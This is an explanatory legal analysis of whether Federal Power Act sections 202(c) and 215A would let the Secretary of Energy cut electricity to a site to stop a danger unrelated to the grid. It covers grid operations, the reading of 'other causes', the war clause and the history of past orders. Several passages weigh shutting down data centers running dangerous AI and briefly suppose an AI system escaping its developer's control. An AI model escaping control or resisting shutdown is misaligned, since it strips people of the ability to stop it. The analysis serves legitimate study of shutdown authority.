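# What counts as an "emergency" under Federal Power Act sections 202(c) and 215A, and whether either allows power to be cut off to stop an outside threat

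## The two statutes and the question they raise

The Federal Power Act, the main federal law on electricity, gives the Secretary of Energy two emergency powers: section 202(c), which dates from 1935, and section 215A, from 2015. Both let the Secretary give orders to power companies at short notice and without a hearing. Congress wrote both out of concern about power outages. Neither explicitly addresses the reverse case, in which the government wants to cut off power to a site because of what the electricity is being used for there. Whether the Secretary could lawfully order that depends on details of the wording, which are hard to follow without some knowledge of how the grid works and who is in charge of it.

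### How electricity reaches a customer

High-voltage transmission lines carry electricity long distances from power plants, and lower-voltage distribution lines deliver it to homes and businesses. Engineers use "load" to mean both the electricity that customers draw and the customers and equipment that draw it. De-energizing a line, a site or a customer means cutting off its electricity.

Some businesses with very high demand, such as heavy industry, buy power directly from the transmission system rather than through a distribution line, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview *Electricity* (2026). Which company can cut off a site's power therefore depends on where the site connects. Some sites also have backup generators, which normally run only when grid supply fails, so they could keep operating after being cut off from the grid.

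Supply and demand on the grid have to match at every moment. The Department of Energy's *How it Works*, an explainer for state and local governments, explains that if supply falls below demand, the frequency of the current drops. Equipment then vibrates and can suffer permanent damage, and generators disconnect to protect themselves. This reduces supply further and can end in the collapse of the whole network.

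Grid operators, which balance supply and demand within a region, are responsible for preventing this. The country has more than sixty. Some are ordinary utilities that balance their own territory. Seven are regional organizations that each do the balancing for many utilities, among them ERCOT (most of Texas), PJM (the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest) and MISO (the central states). These seven cover about two-thirds of the nation's load. They aren't part of any government, own no power plants or lines, and have no enforcement authority over the companies that own the equipment.

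When a shortage threatens, the operator moves through increasingly serious levels of alert. At the lowest level, it calls on every available power plant, whatever the cost, and on imports from neighboring grids. At the next level, it curtails customers, which means it has large industrial users cut their consumption under existing contracts and asks the public to use less. (Curtailment can also mean telling a generator to produce less.) At the highest level, it orders load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers so that demand does not exceed supply. The operator tells each utility how much load to drop, and the utility disconnects circuits, often rotating the outage among neighborhoods and usually sparing hospitals and water treatment plants.

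The American grid already has an established routine, called load shedding, for cutting off customers who have done nothing wrong, but its purpose is always to keep electricity supply and demand in balance. The grid operator tells the utility to reduce load, the utility disconnects circuits, and no federal official needs to take part.

### Who regulates what

States were the first to regulate electricity. Rhode Island's utility commission changed the price at which a generator in the state sold power to the Attleboro Steam and Electric Company in Massachusetts. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that a state could not do this because it burdened interstate commerce. Only Congress could regulate such a sale, and it had not done so. The Congressional Research Service's *Federalism and the Electricity Markets* (2025) recounts how Congress filled this "Attleboro gap" in 1935 by giving the Federal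 Power Commission (FPC) authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to a buyer who will resell the power. States kept authority over retail sales and the permitting of power lines.

Under section 201 of the Act, federal regulation is to extend only to matters that the states do not regulate. The federal commission has no jurisdiction over power plants or local distribution facilities "except as specifically provided" elsewhere in the Act. A federal order that reaches into a power plant, or down to the local wires behind a customer's meter, therefore needs a provision that specifically allows it, and the emergency powers may be such provisions.

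Section 201 also exempts the federal government, states, cities and other local governments, and many electric cooperatives from any provision of the Act that doesn't name them. This exemption is large because American utilities come in several kinds. Investor-owned companies answer to state utility commissions, city-owned utilities mainly to local governments, and cooperatives to their own members.

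The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, now does the FPC's ordinary work. Since 2005 FERC has also overseen reliability through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces technical standards for the bulk-power system. This system includes the interconnected high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable, but not local distribution, where most outages happen. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *U.S. electric system is made up of interconnections and balancing authorities* (2016) describes three networks in the lower 48 states that run largely independently: one in the east, one in the west, and ERCOT. Because ERCOT's network lies entirely within Texas, FERC does not regulate its wholesale market, though federal reliability rules still apply there.

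The Department of Energy (DOE) has little part in this daily regulation, but it holds the section 202(c) power because of how Congress divided the FPC's functions in 1977. The Department of Energy Organization Act, in the U.S. Code's *General transfers*, gave the Secretary of Energy every FPC function except those it assigned to FERC. The U.S. Code lists FERC's functions, which include authority over electricity rates and the ordinary power to make utilities connect their systems, "other than emergency interconnection". Section 202(c) is not on that list, so the power went to the Secretary, effective October 1, 1977. Congress never updated the wording, so section 202(c) still gives the power to "the Commission", which now means the Secretary of Energy.

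The split affects how the government uses the emergency power. In *The President and the Power Grid*, Klass and Owen (2026) describe FERC as a relatively technocratic agency that shapes markets through rules, under the procedural constraints of administrative law. The emergency power belongs instead to a cabinet officer who serves the President and can act first and hold a hearing later, if at all.

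### The two emergency powers

Section 202(c) is the older and simpler of the two statutes. The Secretary may issue an order during a war, or after determining that a shortage of electricity or one of several other causes has created an emergency. Under the U.S. Code, the order can require "such temporary connections of facilities and such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission" of electricity as will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. A typical order lets a power plant exceed its pollution limits during a heat wave. Usually a utility or grid operator asks for the order, but the Secretary can act without a request, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE's Use of Federal Power Act Emergency Authority*. The section sets no general time limit, but an order that may conflict with environmental law expires after at most 90 days unless the Secretary renews it.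 The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the power as broad discretion to require "almost any change" in how the system operates, so long as the change is temporary. ERCOT, whose market is outside FERC's jurisdiction, received an order in early 2026.

Congress added section 215A in the FAST Act of December 2015, a surface transportation law with several energy provisions. Before the Secretary can act under this section, the President must identify a "grid security emergency" in writing. This means, roughly, a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack that harms or imminently threatens critical grid equipment. The Secretary may then order the "emergency measures" the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. The U.S. Code defines this infrastructure as the parts of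 the bulk-power system whose loss would harm national security, economic security, or public health or safety. The Secretary's power also covers the electric equipment that serves designated defense sites. An order lapses after 15 days unless the President certifies in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still necessary.

Section 202(c) has a loose trigger and a definite list of the orders it allows. Section 215A has a tight trigger, also requires action by the President, and lists no specific orders, only a purpose that they must serve. Someone looking for a power to cut electricity off will therefore face different obstacles under each section. The trigger of section 202(c) is also less loose than it was, because a federal appeals court narrowed the meaning of "emergency" in September 2026, in a case about a Michigan coal plant.

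### The question, and where AI comes in

Cutting customers off to protect the grid itself is the easier case, and recent DOE orders go partway toward it. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 DOE authorized PJM and the Southwest Power Pool, another regional grid operator, to move data centers onto their own backup generators during heat waves. By July neither operator had needed to use the authority. The move is meant to leave more power for everyone else, and a data center running on its own generators is off the grid but still computing.

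In the hard case, supply is ample, the lines are sound and nobody is attacking the grid, but some equipment that draws grid power is dangerous for reasons unrelated to the grid. May the Secretary order a utility, a grid operator or the equipment's owner to cut off its power?

"Outside threat" can mean two things here. The first is a threat that comes from outside the power system and damages the grid, such as a hacker or a solar storm. Congress wrote section 215A for exactly such events. The second is a danger that only uses electricity and does its damage elsewhere. Equipment that draws power from the grid while attacking it combines the two, and the law might well treat it differently.

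The question matters mainly because of AI. A common reply to worries about dangerous AI systems is that somebody can just unplug them. If the systems run only in data centers, shutting them down is "relatively technically straightforward", according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees for a model on known infrastructure, but not for activity that has already spread to other systems. But the reply also assumes that somebody has the legal authority to order the shutdown, even against the owner's wishes. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, finds that Congress has enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems. In his leading example, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive in June 2026 to keep two of Anthropic's models from foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the models from everyone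 because it could not sort its users by nationality. A House bill of July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, would create a shutdown power but give it to the Department of Homeland Security, according to the office of Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Without such a law, an official who wants to shut down a data center has to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, and the emergency powers over electricity are an obvious candidate.

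### Four tests

An order cutting off a site's power to stop an outside threat would be lawful only if it passed all four of the following tests.

1. Trigger: is there an emergency of the right kind? The causes in section 202(c) end with the words "or other causes", and much depends on how far those words stretch beyond the supply of electricity. Section 215A has no such catch-all, so a danger has to fit one of the listed attacks or a solar storm.

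2. Command: may the order disconnect load? A real emergency does not entitle the Secretary to do just anything about it. The commands in section 202(c) are to connect, generate, deliver, interchange and transmit, and disconnecting is not among them by name. "Emergency measures" in section 215A is a much roomier phrase, but the measures have to protect or restore the reliability of the grid, and it takes some argument to get from there to a site that is doing the grid no harm.

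3. Addressee: may the Secretary order this party? The candidates are the utility that owns the wires, the grid operator, and the owner of the site. DOE's own rules for section 202(c), in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency Interconnection of Electric Facilities and the Transfer of Electricity*, cover any entity that owns or operates generation, transmission or distribution facilities. An ordinary customer owns none of these, but a customer with a row of diesel generators might. Section 215A extends to "users" as well as owners and operators, though only of critical electric infrastructure or its defense counterpart. City-owned utilities and cooperatives raise a further problem. Congress put section 215A on the list of provisions that override their exemption from the Act, and left section 202(c) off it.

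4. Duration and review: how long could the order last, and would it survive in court? Fifteen days, or even ninety, may be plenty for a heat wave or a damaged substation. Dangerous equipment can be just as dangerous on the sixteenth day. The owner of an expensive site that has gone dark also has every reason to sue.

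## What the text of section 202(c) treats as an emergency

The trigger of section 202(c) is a single clause of about sixty words, and Congress has not changed it since 1935. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 16*, the Secretary can act in either of two situations. One is a war. The other is an emergency that, as the Secretary determines, exists "by reason of" any of these causes:

- a sudden increase in the demand for electricity
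- a shortage of electricity
- a shortage of facilities for generating or transmitting it
- a shortage of fuel or water for power plants
- "other causes"

Each of the first four causes leaves customers wanting more electricity than the system can deliver. For example, air conditioners all come on in a heat wave, a region cannot import enough power from its neighbors, an ice storm brings down transmission lines, or a drought empties the reservoir behind a hydroelectric dam. A site that is dangerous for some other reason, on a grid with power to spare, fits none of the four.

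If a data center suddenly began drawing several hundred megawatts, that could well count as a sudden increase in demand, and it might cause an emergency in a summer when supply was tight. But the emergency would be the strain on the grid, so it would end when the weather cooled or a power plant came back online, even if the equipment was still dangerous. A Secretary who cited a shortage mainly to cut power to the equipment would also have to be ready to show a court that the shortage was real.

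### The Secretary's determination

Outside wartime, the Secretary must make a finding before giving an order, but can do so without notice, a hearing or a report. The finding must cover both the emergency and its cause, because the text treats them separately. Demand jumps on many summer afternoons without creating an emergency. And if a region will probably be short of power plants in ten years, it is hard to say that an emergency "exists" today because of that shortage, even if it is predictable.

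The Act does not define "emergency," so its meaning has to come from ordinary usage and the surrounding words. The interpretation therefore depends heavily on the last item in the list.

### "Or other causes"

On a broad reading, "other causes" means any other cause. In everyday English, an emergency is a sudden situation that calls for immediate action, whatever its cause. Congress could have written "similar causes" or "other causes of shortage" but did neither. It was also legislating for events that nobody could list in advance, which is a good reason to end a list with an open-ended term. A defender of this reading could add that its breadth does little harm, because the Secretary may issue only the orders the section authorizes, which concern connecting facilities and moving power.

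The narrow reading relies on a principle of legal interpretation called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". When a list of specific things ends in a general phrase, courts usually take that phrase to cover only things like the ones listed. If an apartment building banned "drums, trumpets, pianos and other items" after ten at night, residents would not take the ban to cover reading lamps, because the listed items are all noisy. Every cause listed in section 202(c) leaves customers with less electricity than they need, so on this reading "other causes" means other events that do the same.

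Courts don't always read statutes this way. The Supreme Court did in *Yates v. United States* (2015), when it held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a statute that also listed records and documents. But in *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), it declined to read the phrase "any other law enforcement officer" this way, partly because it saw no relevant feature shared by the preceding items. Section 202(c) looks more like the statute in *Yates*, because the feature its listed causes share is plain and Congress wrote "other causes" without the word "any".

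Courts also dislike readings that make words in a statute redundant. The narrow reading is open to that objection if nearly every event that leaves people without power is already a "shortage of electric energy", but "other causes" can still cover events that the named causes may not. Congress listed facilities for generation and transmission but not for distribution, so the failure of local wires is not among the named causes even though it can black out a city. A strike by plant operators, or a legal ruling that forbids a plant to run, leaves the machinery and the fuel intact. Some of these events might count as a "shortage of electric energy", but a drafter who wanted to avoid arguments about it would have had reason to add "other causes".

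The neighboring provisions also support the narrow reading. Section 202(a) concerns securing "an abundant supply of electric energy", and section 202(b) concerns connecting utilities so that they can sell or exchange power. In "any emergency requiring immediate action", section 202(d) permits only temporary connections and the construction of temporary transmission facilities. That only makes sense if extra wires would help with the emergency, so the section supports the narrow reading even though it doesn't list causes. Similarly, an order under section 202(c) must "best meet the emergency", and the available commands are ways of getting electricity to people.

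The two readings give opposite answers when equipment is dangerous but the grid is working normally. On the broad reading, an AI system about to cause serious harm is an emergency with an "other" cause, so it satisfies the trigger. So would a chemical plant leaking gas or a printing press producing counterfeit money on a large scale. As far as the trigger goes, a power over the electricity system would extend to anything that uses electricity. On the narrow reading, the AI system does not qualify, however dangerous it is, because nobody is going to run short of electricity. It would qualify if it were about to attack the grid, but only because of the expected outage.

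In two 2025 orders on Michigan's J.H. Campbell coal plant, DOE cited other causes in addition to a claimed shortage, not in place of one. In May, the Secretary ordered the plant to stay open, citing a shortage of electricity, a shortage of generating facilities "and other causes", as quoted in DOE's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025). DOE's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) quotes nearly the same wording from the August order. When the dispute reached court, DOE stressed in its brief that the authority "expressly includes" rising demand, a shortage of generation facilities "or other causes", as Utility Dive reported.

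DOE's opponents argued for a narrower reading. The Public Interest Organizations' *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, filed against a later order for the same plant, argued that the section covers only "imminent, unexpected shortfalls". The Energy Law Scholars (2025), in a brief supporting Michigan, proposed limiting it to discrete grid crises that are acute and unexpected. The main dispute was over how imminent and how sudden a shortage must be. Neither position required the section to cover dangers unrelated to electricity supply. The D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) then confined the section to risks of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply, which leaves very little of the broad reading.

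### The oil embargo and *Richmond Power & Light*

The same court had considered the purpose of section 202(c) almost fifty years earlier in *Richmond Power & Light v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1978, opinion by Judge Robinson), a case about the 1973 oil embargo.

Utilities in some regions, including New England, burned a lot of oil, while others burned coal and had spare capacity. On November 29, 1973, the FPC, which then held the emergency power, urged utilities to use other fuels as much as possible and to send surplus coal-fired electricity to regions short of oil. People called this voluntary program "coal by wire", since the alternative was to convert the eastern plants to coal and ship coal to them.

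New England's utilities doubted that voluntary help would be enough. On January 10, 1974, their joint organization, the New England Power Pool, petitioned the FPC to use section 202(c) to order every utility east of the Mississippi with excess capacity to supply it. The FPC instead ordered the eastern utilities to tell the pool what spare capacity they had, and called a conference to work out a voluntary arrangement. After five meetings, the buyers, the sellers and the utilities in between had substantially agreed on terms, and the pool asked to withdraw its petition. In August 1974 the FPC allowed the withdrawal and found that the situation did not justify using its emergency powers.

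Richmond Power & Light, an Indiana utility with surplus power to sell, and Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts congressman, went to court. They argued that New England had never received all the coal-generated electricity it first asked for. They also argued that the emergency had continued after the embargo ended, because the country still depended on imported oil that was expensive and might stop coming.

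The court easily rejected the first argument. The embargo was milder than expected, New England received more oil than it had planned on, and voluntary transfers supplied the equivalent of another 1.3 million barrels. The pool never had to interrupt service to its customers.

Robinson's answer to the second argument is the passage that matters here. He wrote that section 202(c) is "aimed at situations in which demand for electricity exceeds supply". It is not aimed, he continued, at situations where supply is adequate but a way of fueling it is "in disfavor". For support he cited the Senate committee's 1935 report on the bill. He also described the emergencies in view as "temporary" and as "epitomized by wartime disturbances". (In the statute, "temporary" actually describes the connections that the agency may order, though the inference to a temporary emergency is natural enough.)

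This is close to the AI case, in which supply is adequate but the government objects to what somebody is doing with the electricity rather than to the fuel used to generate it. Richmond wanted to change how utilities produced power, which is closer to the FPC's business than what a customer uses its computers for.

A footnote supports the same conclusion. In it, Robinson doubted whether energy independence was within the FPC's jurisdiction at all. He relied on *NAACP v. FPC* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that a duty to serve the "public interest" does not give a regulator general authority to promote the public welfare. Robinson was discussing electricity rates, but an order under section 202(c) must also "serve the public interest", and the Supreme Court reasoned that those words take their meaning from the purposes of the statute they appear in. The main purpose it identified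 was plentiful electricity and gas at reasonable prices.

The case has limits as a precedent. The court held only that the FPC's refusal to declare an emergency was reasonable, and did not have to decide whether it would have upheld a declaration. It also deferred to the FPC's interpretation of the statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes, but that change doesn't help the broad reading, because a Secretary who adopted that reading today could not claim deference either. The FPC had also argued that no court could review its decision on whether an emergency existed, and Robinson left that question open.

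### The definition DOE adopted in 1981

DOE inherited the power in 1977 and wrote its own rules for it four years later. The Federal Register's *Rules and Regulations* (1981) contains the rules and a preamble in which DOE answered comments from industry. The rules are still in force in the Code of Federal Regulations, at 10 CFR 205.370 to 205.379.

They define an emergency as "an unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy". The definition goes on to list what might cause one:

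- an unexpected outage or breakdown of generation, transmission or distribution facilities, whether from weather, an act of God or something else that the company could not reasonably have prevented
- a sudden increase in customer demand
- an inability to obtain enough fuel
- a regulatory action that prohibits the use of certain power supply facilities

Two of these, distribution failures and regulatory prohibitions, are not among the causes that Congress listed, so DOE seems to have treated them as "other causes". This is the narrow reading in practice, because DOE accepted a wide range of possible causes but still required a shortage.

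The rest of DOE's rules also concern how short of electricity a company is about to be. A company applying for an order must show that it cannot adequately serve its firm customers (those whose contracts do not let the utility interrupt them) without extra power. It must also describe what it has done to reduce load and to find power voluntarily. DOE set rough thresholds for an inadequate supply of fuel or energy, including a projected deficit of at least 10 percent of the applicant's normal daily energy, and stocks of 30 days or less for coal or 15 days or less for oil, if those stocks are still falling. An applicant with more fuel than that can still claim an emergency.

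Several companies complained in 1981 that the draft definition was too loose. Dow Chemical objected that it covered problems a utility could often control, such as its fuel supply, and so weakened the incentive to plan ahead. The Northwest Power Pool worried that a utility sure of a federal rescue would put off building what it needed. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, suggested limiting orders to a period such as 30 days and requiring a hearing before any extension.

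DOE did not adopt the time limit, but it added language to the definition and explained in the preamble that a utility may rely on the rules during an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself". Under the final text, a long shortage that results from bad planning can be an emergency, but the company then has to make firm arrangements until new facilities are ready, "so that a continuing emergency order is not needed". Both sides in a dispute over a long-running order can cite this text. DOE also wrote that the definition did not broaden its authority beyond the old FPC regulations.

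A danger that does not affect the supply of electricity plainly fails this definition. It would be hard to argue that the Secretary could avoid the definition by acting without an application. Most of the rules concern applications, and the definition covers "emergency" only "as used herein", but the rules also provide for actions that DOE starts on its own motion. Like any agency, DOE must follow its own regulations until it amends them, and no amendment could extend the power beyond what the statute allows.

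In the preamble, DOE also clarified, after the American Hospital Association raised the point, that the rules do not cover hospitals or industrial cogenerators (industrial sites that produce electricity together with useful heat). A data center with backup generators is neither, but the exemption makes it harder to argue that the rules automatically cover any customer who owns a generator.

### The war clause

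The section's other trigger applies "during the continuance of any war in which the United States is engaged". Congress mentioned no shortage or other cause for this trigger, and the Secretary doesn't have to determine that an emergency exists. The arguments about "other causes" therefore don't apply, which makes this the most promising basis for an order against a danger outside the power system.

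Whichever trigger applies, the end of the sentence requires the order to consist of measures that will "best meet the emergency and serve the public interest". The war clause doesn't mention an emergency, so it is unclear what "the emergency" refers to when an order relies on that clause.

The emergency could be the war itself, since Congress may have treated every war as an emergency and excused the Secretary from proving one. The phrase "times of war or other 'emergency' situations" in the D.C. Circuit's 2026 opinion fits this reading. Under this reading, an order would have to help with the war in some way, for instance by sending power to a shipyard ahead of other customers, but would not require a shortage.

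Alternatively, "the emergency" could mean an electricity emergency that arises in wartime, in which case the war clause only spares the Secretary from making the formal finding. Robinson's remark about wartime disturbances gives this reading some support, since he treated them as the model for a section about demand exceeding supply. The 2026 court also stated its holding about inadequate supply for section 202(c) as a whole, with no exception for war. But neither case involved a war, and neither court had to interpret this clause. The wording somewhat favors the first interpretation, because Congress put "or" between the two triggers and attached the list of causes only to the second.

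Congress also left open whether the war must be declared. "Engaged" describes what a country is doing and doesn't suggest a formal act. Congress can specify a formal act when it wants one, as it did in the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which refers to "a declared war". Undeclared wars have also long counted as wars. In *Bas v. Tingy* (1800), the Supreme Court treated the undeclared naval conflict with France as a war under a statute on recaptured ships.

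In *United States v. Averette* (1970), however, the highest military court read the phrase "in time of war" to require a declaration by Congress, and it threw out the court-martial of a civilian contractor who had worked in Vietnam. The judges were reluctant to let an undeclared war expand military power over civilians. A court could be similarly reluctant to let one expand federal power over electricity, where Congress left much of the regulation to the states.

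Congress last declared war in 1942, and the office of Secretary of Energy has existed only since 1977. If the clause requires a declaration, no Secretary has ever been able to use it. If actual fighting is enough, Secretaries could arguably have used it throughout the twenty-year war in Afghanistan without ever finding an emergency. That is a strange result for a section about temporary measures, and a court might avoid it by requiring each order to respond to a real emergency.

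The clause would best support cutting power to dangerous AI hardware if a wartime enemy were using computers on American soil to fight the United States. If "the emergency" is the war, stopping those computers would help to meet it, even on a grid with plenty of power. An AI system escaping its developer's control would not itself be a war, because wars are fought between nations or organized armed groups, and a malfunctioning system is neither. If the system escaped while the country was at war with someone else, the clause could technically be invoked, but cutting off the system would do nothing to meet the emergency of that war.

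## What federal orders treated as emergencies, from 1935 to Winter Storm Uri

Past orders show how the officials who issued them understood the emergency power. The orders don't bind courts, but judges give some weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and kept, and they are suspicious when an agency suddenly finds a large new power in an old statute. A precedent would therefore help anyone who wants to use section 202(c) against a danger outside the power system.

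### The shortages behind the 1935 law

Section 202(c) grew out of the First World War. Power plants then mostly served their own towns, and few lines connected regions. In 1915, two years before the United States entered the war, factory orders from the British, French and Russian governments had already used up the spare electricity around Buffalo and Niagara Falls. Pittsburgh ran out too, and Klass and Owen describe shortages and rolling blackouts throughout the steel-making region.

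The federal government responded mainly by saving fuel. Under a 1917 law on food and fuel, a new Fuel Administration fixed coal prices, banned heating in certain buildings on "Heatless Mondays" and discouraged pleasure driving on "Gasless Sundays". The War Industries Board, which coordinated military purchasing, asked Congress to let the President take central control of existing power systems and develop new power plants, but Congress did not pass the bill.

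After the war, the Secretary of War asked Colonel Charles Keller to find out what had gone wrong with the electricity supply. In his 1921 report, Keller found that some districts had run out of power while capacity elsewhere sat idle. His main recommendation was to build lines between regions so that electricity could flow to wherever demand exceeded supply.

Congress drew on Keller's findings when it wrote section 202(c) in 1935. A Senate committee said the power was temporary and meant "to avoid a repetition of the conditions during the last war". It added that droughts and other natural emergencies could lead to a similar crisis, apparently thinking of the power shortages that drought caused in California between 1918 and 1920. Congress gave the FPC only modest authority to make utilities connect their systems in ordinary times, so the emergency power was an exception to what Congress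 generally wanted.

This history fits the narrow reading of "other causes", because the committee was worried that wars and droughts would cause a lack of electricity. The history also explains the commands Congress chose. If one region is short of power and another has some to spare, the obvious remedy is to connect them and send the power across.

Congress also knew of the opposite remedy, making people use less, because the Fuel Administration had tried it with measures such as Heatless Mondays. Section 202(c) contains nothing like them, which suggests that the drafters were thinking about how to deliver electricity and not about how to withhold it. The omission isn't strong evidence by itself, since the Fuel Administration worked under a different statute and was mostly concerned with coal.

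### The Second World War

A Congressional Research Service report updated on October 1, 2026, gives 29 known uses of section 202(c) before 2000, 22 of them associated with the Second World War. The count of 29 comes from Rolsma's *The New Reliability Override* (2025), which contains the first catalog of every emergency in the section's history. From 2000 to October 2026, the report counts 39 events that led to orders, 23 of them weather events. The two counts aren't quite comparable, because one event can lead to many orders.

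The wartime orders began in the Southeast in 1941. The region's aluminum and metal-alloy plants were expanding quickly to supply the defense program, and the region, which relied on hydroelectric dams, was in a drought. Time magazine reported that rainfall was 50 percent below normal and that some of the Tennessee Valley Authority's reservoirs were down 60 percent. Leland Olds, the FPC's chairman, estimated that the region would be a million kilowatts short by the end of the year.

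In June the FPC found that a sudden increase in demand from defense production had created an emergency in the Southeast, and it issued ten orders the same day. One required a 110,000-volt line to connect the utilities serving New Orleans and Mississippi. Another required a line from a Duke Power substation to one belonging to the Carolina Aluminum Company. The FPC also ordered Carolina Aluminum to run its dams continuously and deliver the power.

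The FPC also wanted people to use less electricity, but for this it issued a "recommendation for curtailment", which asked everyone in the region, public and private, to cut nonessential use. Its staff and the Commonwealth & Southern utility group also worked out a rationing system, due to start on June 16. Atlanta stopped playing baseball at night, according to Time, and many towns dimmed their street lights.

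The FPC ordered companies to supply more power and only recommended that customers use less. It may have doubted that it could order customers to cut back, or it may have expected them to cooperate. President Roosevelt's administration generally preferred cooperation in reducing power use. In one directive on wartime power supply, Roosevelt called for plans, drafted with the industry, for the "curtailment of less essential loads".

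The United States was not yet at war in June 1941, so the FPC could not use the war clause and had to rely on the emergency trigger. At least 14 of the 22 wartime uses came before December 1941, when the United States entered the war. Most of the "wartime" orders were thus ordinary shortage orders, issued because defense factories had raised demand.

The FPC could have relied on the war clause alone after that, but its orders hardly changed. In December 1941 it ordered a connection between Virginia and Maryland, partly to serve a new War Department office building, almost certainly the Pentagon. In 1942 it ordered connections in Florida and Connecticut. In February 1943 it ordered the Washington Water Power Company to deliver electricity for War Department facilities in the Pacific Northwest. That month it also let two utilities in the upper Midwest generate and exchange more power, because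 farms were using more of it to produce food for the war. All of these orders put more electricity where the war effort needed it. Even if the war clause permits orders unrelated to the supply of electricity, the FPC never used it to issue one during World War II, the only declared war since Congress wrote the clause.

In May 1942, the FPC ordered the cities of Jacksonville and Gainesville, along with Florida Power & Light, to build connections, according to the list of orders in Klass and Owen. Section 202(c) does not override the Act's exemption for cities, so these orders are some evidence that the FPC thought it could issue orders to city-owned utilities anyway. They are weak evidence if the cities wanted the connections.

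In November 1941 the FPC ordered utilities to deliver up to 10,000 kilowatts for a single customer, the Pittsburgh Metallurgical Company, which made war materials. An order under section 202(c) can therefore name a single customer, as the FPC did here to make sure the company got its power.

### Peacetime connections, 1947 to 1972

The FPC used the power only seven more times before it handed it over to DOE in 1977. All seven orders concerned connections between neighboring systems:

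- In 1947 it allowed connections in the Pacific Northwest, where demand was rising as the region returned to peacetime business. The order lasted eight years.
- In 1948 it allowed connections in Texas after construction delays, equipment failures and a drop in hydroelectric output. With extensions, these lasted four years and eight months.
- In 1951, during the Korean War, it allowed a link between utilities in Wisconsin and northern Illinois, a region with many defense factories. In 1956 it ordered more capacity between the two states.
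- In 1966 it ordered Georgia Power to connect with Crisp County, which had suffered several outages.
- In 1967 and 1972 it ordered connections for isolated systems in Kentucky and for the city-owned utility in Cleveland, which had no outside help to call on if they ran short.

Some of these orders were closer to permits than to commands. A utility that connected to a neighbor in another state risked coming under federal regulation, and some had avoided interstate sales for that reason. The orders for Texas and for Wisconsin and Illinois let the companies help one another without changing their legal status.

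These emergencies were also much less dramatic than those of 1941. In Kentucky and Cleveland the FPC was guarding against potential shortages, and neither order had an end date. A Secretary could cite these orders to defend a long-running order, or one based on a risk that hasn't yet materialized. They offer less support than they seem to, because a connection can sit unused for years until somebody needs it, while an order that forces a company to do something costly every day is a heavier burden and harder to call temporary.

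No one used section 202(c) between 1972 and December 2000, when DOE issued its first order under it. The FPC declined to use the section during the oil embargo, in the decision that led to *Richmond Power & Light*.

### California, Long Island and Washington, 2000 to 2007

That first order concerned the California energy crisis. Many power plants were out of service, low water had reduced hydroelectric output, and the state's new electricity market was in turmoil. On December 14, 2000, DOE ordered certain companies to generate, deliver and transmit electricity whenever the California Independent System Operator, the state's main grid operator, asked for it. DOE issued the order for seven days, then extended it into 2001.

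The California emergency had more to do with money than any other up to 2024. Some sellers had power available but were reluctant to sell it to the state's utilities, which were running out of cash. If a reluctance to sell isn't literally a "shortage of electric energy", it is a good example of an "other cause". But DOE was still trying to prevent a lack of electricity for Californians.

The next two orders concerned the Cross-Sound Cable, an undersea power line between Connecticut and Long Island. The cable was ready to run but stood idle because part of it lay too shallow in New Haven harbor to satisfy its permits. In August 2002, DOE was worried about supply on Long Island and ordered the cable's owner to operate it, which it did for 47 days. On August 14, 2003, a blackout spread across the Northeast, the upper Midwest and part of Canada. The same day, according to the Department of Energy's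 *DOE 202(c) Orders Issued Prior to 2020*, DOE directed the grid operators of New York and New England to have the cable switched back on. That order was to last 18 days, but DOE extended it into 2004.

The third case began in August 2005, when the Mirant Corporation decided to stop generating at its Potomac River plant in Virginia, just outside Washington. The District of Columbia's utility commission asked DOE to keep the plant running, because central Washington could not meet reliability standards without it. In December DOE agreed that a shutdown would probably cause outages and ordered Mirant to continue generating. With renewals, the orders lasted 558 days.

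Washington had not lost power when DOE acted, and nearly four months had passed since the commission's request. DOE evidently thought that a serious risk of outages in the near future could be an emergency. The 2025 orders that kept retiring coal plants open resemble this one, but those retirements had been planned for years, and no regulator or grid operator had asked DOE to intervene. In the Potomac case, the local regulator asked for help after the owner suddenly decided to stop operating the plant.

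### Hurricanes and the Texas border

DOE issued three orders that let the Texas grid supply power to neighboring areas after Hurricanes Rita (2005), Ike (2008) and Laura (2020). The orders lasted 34, 48 and 46 days, respectively. Each allowed CenterPoint Energy, the utility that owns the wires in the Houston area, to connect to the system of Entergy, which serves part of eastern Texas outside ERCOT's network.

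The Public Interest Organizations' *Exhibit to Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay* (2026) reproduces the Laura order, which shows how such a connection works. A permanent 138,000-volt line already ran between the towns of Dayton and Crosby. The FPC had authorized it in 1958 for emergencies only, and the companies kept it disconnected at both ends. On August 26, 2020, the day before the hurricane reached land, CenterPoint asked for permission to use it. Secretary Dan Brouillette signed the order the next afternoon, and it stayed in effect until October 12. Under the order, utilities outside FERC's jurisdiction would stay outside it if they made temporary connections, much as the FPC had done for Texas in 1948.

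The "threat to human life and health" that Brouillette described in his order came from large areas going without reliable electricity, and the order was meant to help by restoring power. Taken alone, the phrase could cover many other dangers, including some that AI might cause. But the Secretary of Energy did not use section 202(c) to deal with the other ways a hurricane kills people, such as by flooding their homes.

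### From connecting utilities to lifting pollution limits

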